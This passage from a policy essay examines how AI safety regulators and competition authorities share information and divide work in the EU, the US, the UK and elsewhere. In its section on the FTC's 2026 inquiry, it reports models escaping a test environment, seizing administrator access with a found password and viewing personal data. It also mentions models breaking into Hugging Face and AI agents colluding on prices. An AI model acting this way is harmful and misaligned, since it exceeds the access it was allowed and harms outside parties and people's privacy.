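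The duty could still be valuable because inspectors might notice something that a competition authority would not have known to ask for. A competition authority that demands documents normally has to explain what it is investigating and why it needs them. A company can challenge a demand for its whole training dataset if the connection to the suspected breach is weak. Market surveillance authorities can check compliance without suspecting a cartel. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, they get full access to the documentation and to the training and testing datasets, where relevant and necessary for their tasks. They can also obtain source code if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other methods or found them insufficient.

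Little of this will happen soon. The duty to report has applied only since 2 August 2026, so the first annual reports are probably due in 2027. The Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those dates, inspectors will have few reasons to look closely at the systems they have the best access to.

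### Whether the AI Office has the same duty

The largest developers will mostly deal with the AI Office instead of national inspectors. Under the Omnibus, the Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying model. This would normally include a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. The Office also supervises AI in the very large platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated under the DSA. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. This exclusive competence took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Competition authorities will hear from a safety body about these systems only if the AI Office has a duty to report, or chooses to.

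The text supports arguments both for and against applying Article 74(2) to the AI Office. Article 75a gives the Office "all the powers" of a market surveillance authority when it supervises these systems. Reporting to competition authorities is an obligation, and a body can have another's powers without its obligations. But in recital 33, part of the explanatory preamble, the European Parliament and Council described the Office as needing all the "powers and responsibilities" of such an authority. EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, though a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack. The act also treats references to the AI Office as references to the Commission, so if Article 74(2) applied to the Office, the Commission would be reporting partly to itself, and only the report to national competition authorities would add much.

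The Omnibus may even stop the Office from sharing information. Under Article 75a(8), information that the Office collects with these powers "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the AI Act. Similarly, according to the recital on AI in large platforms, officials may use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the DSA, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If the same approach applies to competition law, an AI Office official who found an exclusionary contract could not give it to a colleague in DG COMP for use in a case without the company's consent.

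One reply is that reporting under Article 74(2) is one of the AI Act's purposes, so a report would comply with the restriction. That works only if the Office has a duty to report. Another reply is that a tip is different from evidence. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use information from the Commission's competition files as evidence in their own cases, but could treat it as a reason to open a procedure. By analogy, the Office might be able to tell DG COMP that a company's contracts may be worth examining, and DG COMP could then demand them using its own powers. The Court was applying different legislation, though, and a careful official would want legal advice before relying on its decision.

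The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, as opposed to the products built on them, under a separate part of the act that has no counterpart to Article 74(2). It may learn a great deal of interest to DG COMP about a developer's computing power, partners and distribution, but it has no express duty to report it. DG COMP is also limited in what it can share with the Office, because the Commission may use information gathered with its competition powers only for the purpose for which it acquired it. If DG COMP found evidence of a concealed safety test while investigating an abuse of dominance, it could not simply send the file to the AI Office. National inspectors therefore have a clearer legal route to a competition authority, which is a separate body, than the AI Office and DG COMP have to each other as departments of the Commission.

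### What the confidentiality rule allows

The duty to report operates alongside Article 78, the AI Act's general confidentiality rule. Article 78 requires the Commission, the market surveillance authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to protect business secrets, intellectual property, source code and the integrity of investigations. The purpose, according to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Companies will also hand over more information if they expect officials to keep it confidential.

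The act's confidentiality rules do not override the annual report required by Article 74(2). Article 78(4) preserves authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's version of the amended act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An inspector can therefore report a confidential contract to a competition authority, which must also keep it confidential.

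Article 78(4) may also permit earlier reports. The annual duty is a minimum, and nothing in Article 74(2) forbids an inspector to contact the competition authority immediately. But the inspector would need a right to share the information, and the act only preserves existing rights. National law may provide one in some countries, but elsewhere the inspector may have to wait for the annual report, the only disclosure that the law clearly authorizes.

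Two other provisions make the wait a bigger problem. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk and exercising their powers, so they can't collect commercial contracts in case they interest someone else. They must also delete the data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. An inspector who finishes a safety check in March might have to delete a contract months before her authority writes its report. She could keep a note for the report, and the duty to report is arguably a purpose of its own, but the competition authority might receive only a description of the relevant clause.

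### One contract followed through the system

Suppose a national inspector is checking a recruitment tool in February 2028, soon after the rules for such systems take effect. The tool's maker built it on another company's general-purpose model, so the national authority is in charge, not the AI Office. The AI Act requires the maker and its supplier to set out in a written agreement what information and technical access the maker will get. The inspector asks for the agreement and finds a clause that bars the maker from using models from the supplier's rivals for five years. She then finds the same clause in the contracts of two of the maker's competitors.

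Nothing in the AI Act bans such a clause, so she cannot act on it herself, but it could clearly interest a competition authority. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence, EU Regulation and Competition Law Enforcement* (2025) summarizes the Commission's 2024 policy brief on generative AI, whose concerns include exclusivity arrangements that shut out or marginalize rivals. Three contracts do not prove a breach. That would depend on the supplier's market power and on how many customers it had bound with such clauses, and the inspector has no way to find out either.

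Suppose she finds the clause on 10 February 2028. Her authority sends its annual report at the end of each January, so the next one goes out on 31 January 2029, 356 days later. If she had found the clause in the middle of the reporting year, the wait would have been about six months. The competition authority then has to read the report, decide whether to open a case and request the contracts itself, and the AI Act sets no deadline for any of these steps. By the time the competition authority sends its first questions, the exclusivity clause will have been in force for more than one of its five years.

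Under the earlier wording, "without delay", the report might have arrived within days or weeks. The other time limits in the act suggest how much lower a priority competition became:

| What has to happen under the AI Act | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| National inspectors report a possible competition issue | Once a year |
| National bank supervisors report an issue relevant to the European Central Bank | "Without delay" (a recommendation) |
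| Inspectors give documents to a fundamental-rights body that needs them | "Without undue delay" |
| The AI Office gives a national authority relevant information about a model, on a justified request | 30 days |
| A company corrects or withdraws a system that breaks the rules | At most 15 working days |
| The AI Office tells a national authority whether it will act on its request | Four months |

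Reporting only once a year does less harm where the competition authority has other sources. Rivals who lose customers to exclusive contracts have good reason to complain, and DG COMP can find cases without the AI Act. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, reported that the Commission opened two investigations under Article 102 in December 2025, one into Meta's policy restricting other AI providers' access to WhatsApp and the other into Alphabet's use of publishers' content for AI. The yearly report would matter most for conduct that outsiders cannot see, such as a restriction hidden in technical documentation. It would matter less in countries where AI inspectors and competition officials work for the same body.

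### What a competition authority owes another regulator

The EU's courts have developed a broader duty to cooperate, which runs in the opposite direction. It is based on the principle of "sincere cooperation" in the Treaty on European Union, under which the EU and its member states must help each other carry out tasks that arise from the treaties. The leading judgment for competition authorities is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), which the Court of Justice delivered on 4 July 2023.

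In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, prohibited Facebook (now Meta) from requiring people who used the social network to let it combine their Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites. The authority considered this requirement an abuse of Facebook's dominant position. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, in finding that users had not validly consented. Meta objected that only data protection authorities could decide whether a company had broken the GDPR. A court in Düsseldorf asked the Court of Justice whether that was right.

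The Court held that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR when it needs that finding to establish an abuse of dominance. Access to personal data has become an important part of competition in the digital economy, and an assessment that left out data protection rules would ignore this. But the competition authority does not replace the data protection authority, and it must cooperate with that authority before it rules.

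The competition authority's duties depend on how far the data protection authority has got. If the data protection authority has already decided on the same or similar conduct, the competition authority may not depart from that decision, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law. If the earlier decision is unclear, or the data protection authority is still investigating, the competition authority must consult it and find out whether to wait. The competition authority must also consult if nobody has examined the conduct but it believes the company is breaking the GDPR. The data protection authority must then answer within a reasonable time. If it raises no objection or does not reply, the competition authority may continue. The Bundeskartellamt had contacted the data protection authorities before its decision, and according to the judgment they had raised no objection.

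The judgment concerned data protection, but its principle is general. The DMA High-Level Group's *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence* cites the case as showing that national and EU authorities must cooperate sincerely when they enforce EU law. The principle should therefore apply to the AI Act, which requires a model developer to give technical information to companies that build on its model. Suppose that a dominant developer gives very little to companies that compete with its own products, and that a national competition authority wants to treat this breach of the AI Act as part of an abuse. Only the Commission can enforce the act's rules on models. On the reasoning in *Meta*, the competition authority would have to ask the Commission's AI Office first, and it could not contradict a decision the Office had already taken.

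This duty to consult gives the AI Office a stronger position than Article 74(2) gives competition authorities, because a company could challenge a decision by an authority that had failed to consult. But the duty arises only when a competition authority has to interpret another regulator's law. In the example of the two developers who agree to hold back their models for six months, a competition authority could judge the agreement under Article 101 without interpreting the AI Act, and *Meta* would not clearly oblige it to ask the AI Office whether the models were dangerous. If the developers argued that the AI Act required the delay, the authority would probably have to ask. The judgment is also hard to apply when DG COMP brings the case, because DG COMP and the AI Office are both part of the Commission, which would have to rely on its internal consultation instead.

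### The High-Level Group's paper on AI

The EU also has a forum, the High-Level Group, with the basis in legislation that a House of Lords committee wanted for the DRCF. Article 40 of the DMA set it up to advise the Commission and help keep digital rules consistent. It brings together European networks of regulators, so it covers far more countries than the British forum, but like the DRCF it cannot decide cases or overrule a member.

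According to LexBlog, the High-Level Group's members represent the telecoms regulators' body BEREC, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, the European Competition Network, the consumer protection network, and the group of audiovisual media regulators. The European Data Protection Supervisor has a role under the AI Act, but only as the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions and agencies. The group does not include the AI Board, which represents the member states under the AI Act, or the national market surveillance authorities as a group. The Commission chairs the High-Level Group, so AI Office staff could attend on its behalf, and some national regulators may hold AI Act duties alongside their other work. The AI Act also requires the AI Board to cooperate, "as appropriate", with EU networks in fields that include competition,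 so cooperation could develop through the Board.

At the second meeting of the group's sub-group on AI, on 10 April 2025, the Commission presented a paper on where AI markets might be closed or unfair, then asked members to describe how their own laws overlapped. The joint paper came out of those contributions. The High-Level Group endorsed it on 12 December 2025, and the copy in the Commission's register is stamped 17 December. The paper seems to have become public that month, since LexBlog's account of its contents was evidently written before the end of the year. Observers noted it on the register in May 2026.

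Its main findings concern competition. AI services depend on cloud computing, which a few companies control. Gatekeepers are building AI assistants into their existing products, which can make it hard for rivals to reach customers and tempts the gatekeepers to favour their own services. They also hold data on how people use those products. The DMA High-Level Group thought that exclusive access to such data, combined with exclusive partnerships, might give them an advantage nobody else could match. It wanted more clarity about how far the DMA covers AI services, since the law does not list AI as a category of service.

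The second half of the paper is about overlaps between laws. A gatekeeper's AI product can fall under both the DMA, which sets rules in advance, and competition law, which authorities apply after the event. The members also found a tension between the DMA, which can require a company to share data to reduce its advantage, and the GDPR, which limits the processing of personal data to what is necessary. The laws also use inconsistent terms for AI, and their different transparency rules may require companies to provide more information than users can absorb.

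The paper discusses the AI Act mainly where it resembles consumer protection. It covers the Act's bans on manipulative techniques, which overlap with rules against deceptive website design, and its provisions on transparency and explaining decisions to the people affected. It does not discuss the duties on developers of models with systemic risk, such as evaluating dangerous capabilities and protecting the model against theft. Of the duties in the AI Act, these are the most likely to conflict with a demand for openness, for example when a gatekeeper says that giving rivals access would be unsafe. The omission is understandable because no member of the group is responsible for those duties.

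The proposal at the end of the DMA High-Level Group paper differs between two copies. In the register copy, the sub-group suggests continuing its work "in order to establish mechanisms of effective cooperation", including on enforcement. In the copy on the Danish competition authority's website, the aim is only to "explore possible mechanisms". The Danish copy also lacks a sentence suggesting that regulators treat AI as a general-purpose technology found across digital markets. The texts are otherwise nearly identical. Under either wording, the members had committed to further discussion but had not agreed who would tell whom about a case, or when.

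### Whether a competition breach can be a systemic risk

Some lawyers think the AI Office might also learn about competition problems from developers themselves. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents to the Office. If a large breach of competition law counted as such a risk, the Office would receive information about it directly and would have to form a view on competition matters to supervise the developer.

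The law firm DLA Piper argues in *Can GenAI providers bear antitrust liability under EU law?* (2026) that a model could pose a systemic risk under the AI Act if it helped thousands of companies coordinate their prices. This could harm consumers and the structure of markets across the EU. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale, and has "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the model's reach or from negative effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The firm adds that the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models already lists a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems among the things developers should document.

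Collusion between models is the most plausible example of a harm to competition that is also a risk specific to a model's capabilities. The British regulators' review of simulated markets, in which AI agents settled on high prices without instructions to do so, suggests how it might arise. An exclusive contract like the one in the recruitment example would be hard to call such a risk, however much it harmed competition, because a company's lawyers could write the same contract for any product.

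Even if collusion qualifies as a systemic risk, developers may not have to report it. The act defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Higher prices don't clearly fall into any of these categories. A duty to report would also create a problem for the competition authorities it was meant to help. In EU competition cases, officials cannot force a company to admit that it broke the law, and a developer would object to making much the same admission to the AI Office, which might then pass it on to the competition authorities.

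DLA Piper itself calls the point unsettled and leaves open whether a developer would also have to notify a competition authority. It still recommends that developers include competition law in their risk assessments. This is sensible advice because DG COMP could fine a company however the AI Office reads Article 3(65), but the Office has no clear right to expect assessments that cover competition law.

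## One authority with both jobs

Several countries combine the two jobs to some degree, usually because they have added AI to the work of an older authority. Ireland, for example, has designated its Competition and Consumer Protection Commission as one of its authorities under the AI Act, Euronews (2025) reported. If the commission's inspectors found the five-year exclusivity clause in the recruitment tool's contract, they could tell their colleagues who enforce competition law without waiting for the annual report that Article 74(2) requires. The largest such authority is the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which in 2026 used its consumer protection powers to investigate safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

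### Arguments for and against a single body

A single body can decide from one set of facts. In the example of the six-month delay, the CMA would judge the developers' agreement, and AISI would do any testing of their models. A combined authority could have its engineers examine the models while its lawyers examined the agreement, so it would know how real the danger was before it ruled on the delay. There would be no dispute about whose remit covered the agreement, and the developers would have one office to approach and one decision to challenge in court. They also could not tell one regulator that a model was dangerous and another that it was harmless.

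The legislature can also tell a combined body which aim comes first, whereas two separate regulators with equal standing have no such ranking between them. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority shares competition powers with the CMA and also regulates air safety. When it regulates air traffic services, the Transport Act 2000 requires it to put its duty to maintain a high standard of safety ahead of its duties to customers.

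The main argument against a combined body is that it may sacrifice one aim for the other without anyone outside noticing. When two separate authorities disagree, each has some reason to make its view known. In a combined body, a director could drop a competition case because the company was helping with safety tests, and the public might never learn about the case.

The history of two American agencies offers some support for this worry. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974, largely because critics thought it put promotion ahead of safety. The Minerals Management Service collected revenue from offshore oil drilling and policed its safety. The government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in 2010. The comparison probably overstates the danger, because both agencies had a stake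 in the growth of the industry they policed, while a competition authority has no stake in the profits of AI companies. A combined authority would still have to split its budget and its leaders' attention between the two jobs, and it could more easily show that it had lowered prices than that it had prevented a disaster.

Critics can also object to the power such a body would have. If one authority could inspect a company's models, block its mergers and order changes to its products, the company might give in to a weak case in one area to avoid trouble in another. A government that wanted to punish or protect the company would need to influence only one set of officials.

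### The two sides of the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's two main jobs come from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Bureau of Competition handles mergers and other antitrust matters, the Bureau of Consumer Protection handles fraud, advertising, privacy and data security, and the Bureau of Economics advises both. Each bureau has its own director and lawyers, but the same commissioners vote on whether to sue. The chair chooses the directors and largely sets the agenda.

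Both sides of the agency had dealt with the AI companies before 2026. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, and a year later its staff published a report on the competition issues. On the consumer side, the FTC demanded information from OpenAI in 2023 about false statements by ChatGPT and the security of users' data. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to describe how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children.

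The legal test for unfairness also involves both aims. Congress allows the FTC to treat a practice as unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid, and the injury is not outweighed by benefits "to consumers or to competition". Suppose a developer lets anyone download a powerful model, which helps small rivals but also fraudsters. To call the release unfair, the FTC would have to weigh the fraud against the benefit to competition, a benefit that a separate safety body might never consider.

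Deception is simpler to prove. The FTC has to show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. An example is a claim that a product is safer than the company's own tests suggest.

Information can move between the FTC's bureaus more easily than between the CMA and AISI, or between the EU's AI Office and DG COMP. The FTC Act generally allows authorized staff anywhere in the agency to use documents it has obtained by compulsion. If a consumer protection lawyer found an exclusivity agreement among a developer's safety records, she could show it to the Bureau of Competition. The agency can also share such documents with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential. CAISI enforces no law, so it may not qualify.

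The FTC is only a partial example of a single authority. It shares civil antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, and only the Justice Department can prosecute cartels. If the FTC decided that the developers' six-month delay was justified, the Justice Department could still sue them. The FTC also has no law on advanced AI to enforce and no testing teams like AISI's, so it approaches safety through general consumer protection rules.

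### The 2026 inquiry into safety incidents

The FTC opened its inquiry in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and confirmed it on 30 September. *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes the inquiry as the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents. In the story, a senior official says the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was worried about the companies before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but the break-in made the matter more urgent.

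On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. The FTC Act lets the agency use them to obtain documents, written answers and testimony before it decides whether to sue. A company can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw a demand, and if the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce it.

Each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC wanted documents on security incidents and the companies' safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). It probably asked for the marketing materials because a deception case requires comparing a company's claims with the facts. For Anthropic, the subjects were consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing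 flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*).

OpenAI replied that safety was a top priority and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Anthropic made no statement in the first reports, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). It responded most fully in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where it disclosed the demand and warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

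The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company pitched its shares to investors. A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The agency also planned to question METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates models for dangerous abilities. Developers voluntarily show METR their unreleased systems, and they may become more careful about what they show if the FTC can demand METR's records.

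### How far consumer law reaches

An incident described in Anthropic's prospectus shows how the unfairness test might apply. According to Almazora, an error during cybersecurity testing with an outside partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Four models reached real computer systems outside it, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password, took administrator control of another organization's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

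Neither that organization nor the person could reasonably have avoided the harm, since they had no part in the test. The mistaken connection also seems to have brought no benefit to consumers or competition, even if the testing itself was valuable. The FTC would have difficulty showing substantial injury. Harm to one person may be too little, so the agency would probably have to argue that the company's practices were likely to cause much more. Ferguson seems somewhat willing to hold developers responsible for this kind of harm. In September, he suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for any harm if the tests end in hacking, BNN Bloomberg reported.

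Court decisions on data security both help and limit the FTC. In 2015, in a case against the hotel group Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency could treat poor data security as an unfair practice. Three years later, another appeals court overturned an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do. An order telling a developer to "make its models safe" would probably fail for the same reason. The FTC would have to name particular tests or safeguards, which takes the kind of expertise CAISI has, but the FTC Act doesn't require it to consult CAISI.

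The FTC's penalties are weaker than the EU's. It usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, but it can seek an order, which often lasts twenty years, and ask a court for penalties if the company breaks it. Anthropic's warning about design changes suggests that such an order can still be demanding.

The inquiry gives critics of a powerful single authority a little evidence. Ferguson leads both halves of the FTC and co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's task force on AI. In October the task force told the industry to report incidents immediately and fix them. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, leaving only Republicans. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political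 backlash’ over AI safety*). Curi thought the demand for testimony appeared to confirm the warning. But OpenAI received a document demand too, and an agency investigating rogue AI would have had good reason to question Anthropic whatever its politics.

Ferguson's view of competition could also affect how he treats safety. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that he has accused AI companies of trying to frighten the public into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller rivals. If he suspects that safety rules protect large companies, he may prefer punishing individual incidents, as the FTC is now preparing to do, to writing general duties. That may be sensible, but in a combined agency nobody with equal authority has the job of arguing against it.

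### State attorneys general

U.S. state attorneys general also do both jobs. They enforce their states' antitrust laws, such as California's Cartwright Act and New York's Donnelly Act, and can sue under federal antitrust law on behalf of residents. They also enforce consumer protection law, and in California and New York, new laws on the most advanced AI give them a role.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. A developer that fails to publish or report, makes a false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for that penalty. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, also relies on the state's attorney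 general for enforcement. It sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its requirements are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Suppose a developer's Californian framework promises to hold back any model that gives serious help to cyberattackers until the company has fixed the problem. If it releases such a model anyway, the attorney general can sue it for breaking the promise. If it made the promise under an agreement with a rival, so that neither would lose customers by waiting, the same attorney general could investigate the agreement under the Cartwright Act. A developer can avoid the antitrust risk by deciding alone, because a company's own decision to wait is not an agreement with a competitor. For example, OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it would halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model performed poorly in safety tests.

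An authority that enforces both safety and competition law may not have all the information it needs. Californian developers send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which can pass them on, and New York has put its AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services. The attorneys general decide whether to sue, but they depend on other offices or outside experts to judge how dangerous a model is.

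So far the states have used their older laws more visibly. On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Florida's attorney general had asked a court in September for a temporary injunction against the company over what he called inadequate safety measures. Because fifty states can bring such cases, no single official can quietly give up one of the two aims nationwide. However, a company may face several interpretations of its duties.

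### National authorities under the EU's AI Act

EU countries may combine the roles. The European Commission's *Article 70* lets them use one or more authorities, according to their "organisational needs". *The AI Act* (Zenner, 2024) notes that this allows them to appoint a competition authority. Few have given a competition authority the leading role.

Ireland's competition commission shares AI oversight with several other authorities, including the central bank, the media regulator and the data protection commission, and the government planned a national AI office to coordinate them. The competition commission can therefore connect an AI problem with a competition problem only when the system falls within its share of the work. If the data protection commission found the exclusivity clause, it would still have to report it to another body.

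Latvia chose its Consumer Rights Protection Centre as the single point of contact for the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The centre has experience with consumer complaints and unsafe products, but a separate Competition Council has traditionally handled Latvia's competition cases.

France planned a larger role for the DGCCRF, the economy ministry's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control. Under a plan the government presented in September 2025, the directorate would coordinate the many authorities involved and act as the contact point. The plan needed legislation, and the Commission's list still had no entry for France in spring 2026. The DGCCRF investigates suspected competition breaches and can settle small local cases, but the independent Autorité de la concurrence rules on large cases and mergers.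 The plan would therefore put AI supervision close to competition investigators without giving one body the final say on both. The DGCCRF also answers to a minister, who may want AI companies to invest in France.

Poland's AI law, most of which took effect on 11 August 2026, made a new board, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, the national market surveillance authority, with administrative support from the digital ministry (Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce*, 2026). Government drafts of the law reserved a seat for UOKiK, the Polish competition and consumer authority, alongside the regulators for finance, telecoms and broadcasting. A competition official in that seat could see a problem in an AI case as it arose and comment before the commission decided. UOKiK would still run its own competition cases, so the two bodies would share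 information and decisions on AI without merging.

The Polish commission has little record to judge. In September the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, was still settling how to choose the commission's chair, and it gave the right to nominate candidates to its speaker or any 35 members (Łozińska, 2026, *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?*). The commission could start work in November at the earliest, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026). As its name suggests, it may face another conflict, because it has to help Polish companies develop AI as well as supervise them. That combination is closer to the old Atomic Energy Commission's than anything a seat for UOKiK would create.

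### Singapore, Australia and Canada

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) enforces a competition code for telecoms and media and also runs an AI testing programme. Major telecoms mergers need its approval. It developed AI Verify, a set of tools that companies can use to test their AI systems against principles such as safety and fairness. In 2025 the IMDA and the foundation that runs AI Verify published the results of a pilot that paired 17 organizations using AI with 16 specialist testing companies.

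The IMDA can therefore draw on both kinds of expertise. It has had little need to choose between safety and competition, because its tests are voluntary and its competition powers cover telecoms and media, not AI developers in general. A separate body, the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore, would normally deal with an agreement between two developers to delay their models.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) has a wider mandate, enforcing competition law, consumer law and product safety rules across most of the economy. In October 2025 it sued Microsoft, alleging that the company had misled roughly 2.7 million customers when it added its AI assistant, Copilot, to Microsoft 365 and raised the price. The ACCC says Microsoft did not properly tell customers that they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot. The case rests on consumer law, but competition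 officials also take an interest when companies add new AI products to software that people already use. Combining consumer and competition work in one authority works well here, because customers who know about the cheaper plan can refuse the bundle.

Australia chose to put its AI Safety Institute in the industry department rather than the ACCC, despite the ACCC's broad authority. The ACCC's experience recalling dangerous toys and batteries does not give it the expertise to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, so the government would have had to build that expertise there.

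In Canada, the Competition Bureau and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2024, both belong to one department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The institute funds and carries out research on the risks of advanced AI. The bureau consulted the public on AI and competition in 2024 and reported the feedback in January 2025. The head of the bureau enforces competition law independently, so the minister cannot settle a conflict in a particular case by telling both bodies what to do.

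## The case against safety exceptions in competition law

Many competition officials and lawyers think that competition authorities should treat AI developers who cooperate on safety like any other rivals. They object to an antitrust exemption, a law that would stop authorities from challenging safety agreements. Without one, if two developers in Canada agreed to delay their models, the Competition Bureau would decide for itself whether to bring a case, and the Competition Tribunal or the criminal courts would decide whether the agreement was lawful. These officials and lawyers don't want to ban safety cooperation, and the lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, finds that existing law allows more of it than the debate suggests.

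The case against safety exceptions rests on three claims: that competition makes AI safer, that companies have used safety as a cover for cartels, and that public authorities should set any limits on AI development. A person can accept one without the others, and the officials who spoke in 2026 did not all rely on the same one.

### What competition officials said in 2026

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was asked about this cooperation in an interview on 16 April. He would not discuss it specifically but said that his division monitored such things in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He said the division's core mission was promoting competition and "cracking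 down on unlawful collaborations", but he was also open to "creative solutions".

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and an antitrust exemption to let rivals coordinate it. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson responded at Georgetown University on 15 September. He did not name Anthropic, and he said he was giving his personal opinion and that the president would set federal AI policy. But he said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulations and an exemption. He thought they were seeking barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

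Two days later Teresa Ribera, the European commissioner for competition, spoke at Fordham University's antitrust conference in New York. According to the European Commission, she said a key focus of her enforcement had been to stop large technology companies from extending their dominance into AI. She also argued that competition reduces AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The same article reported that a senior US official was more cautious and said enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

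By October the administration's position had hardened. After the companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, the administration called the effort "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

None of these statements was a ruling on an actual agreement. The American officials also seem to have had a different concern from Ribera's. Assefi wanted the United States to be "a giant" in AI, and his predecessor, Gail Slater, had titled her speech on the subject *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*. Their argument is that rivalry makes AI better or faster, which does not imply that it makes AI safer.

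### Whether rivalry makes AI safer

Ribera's claim has a plausible mechanism. Businesses want AI agents that don't delete their files or leak their data, so a developer with a more reliable product can win customers from a careless one. Rivals have good reason to find and publicize each other's faults. With several independent developers, a country also does not depend on one company's judgement. MLex (2026) reported that Ribera warned in June that AI was helping to concentrate economic, technological and informational power in a few hands. A company with that much power could resist a safety body as easily as it could resist a competitor.

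A cartel among German carmakers shows what can happen when companies stop competing to make their products less harmful. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three had technology that could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, but for more than five years they avoided competing to do so. If they had competed, some of their cars would probably have been cleaner.

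But rivalry mainly improves what buyers can see. Economists found this in English hospitals, which the government has twice encouraged to compete. In the 1990s, hospitals competed on price as well as service, and nobody published their death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found that competition shortened waiting times, which buyers could observe, but raised deaths from heart attacks. After 2006, the government fixed prices and patients could compare hospitals' quality. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) found that competition saved lives under these rules.

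Competition between AI developers is more likely to reduce everyday failures than the severe misuse that AISI tests for. A retailer will notice if its shopping assistant pays refunds to the wrong people. But it will probably not notice that the same model could help a stranger attack a power station, and the people harmed by the attack may never have bought the model. Publishing test results would help, as it did with hospitals, but only if customers cared about harm to other people.

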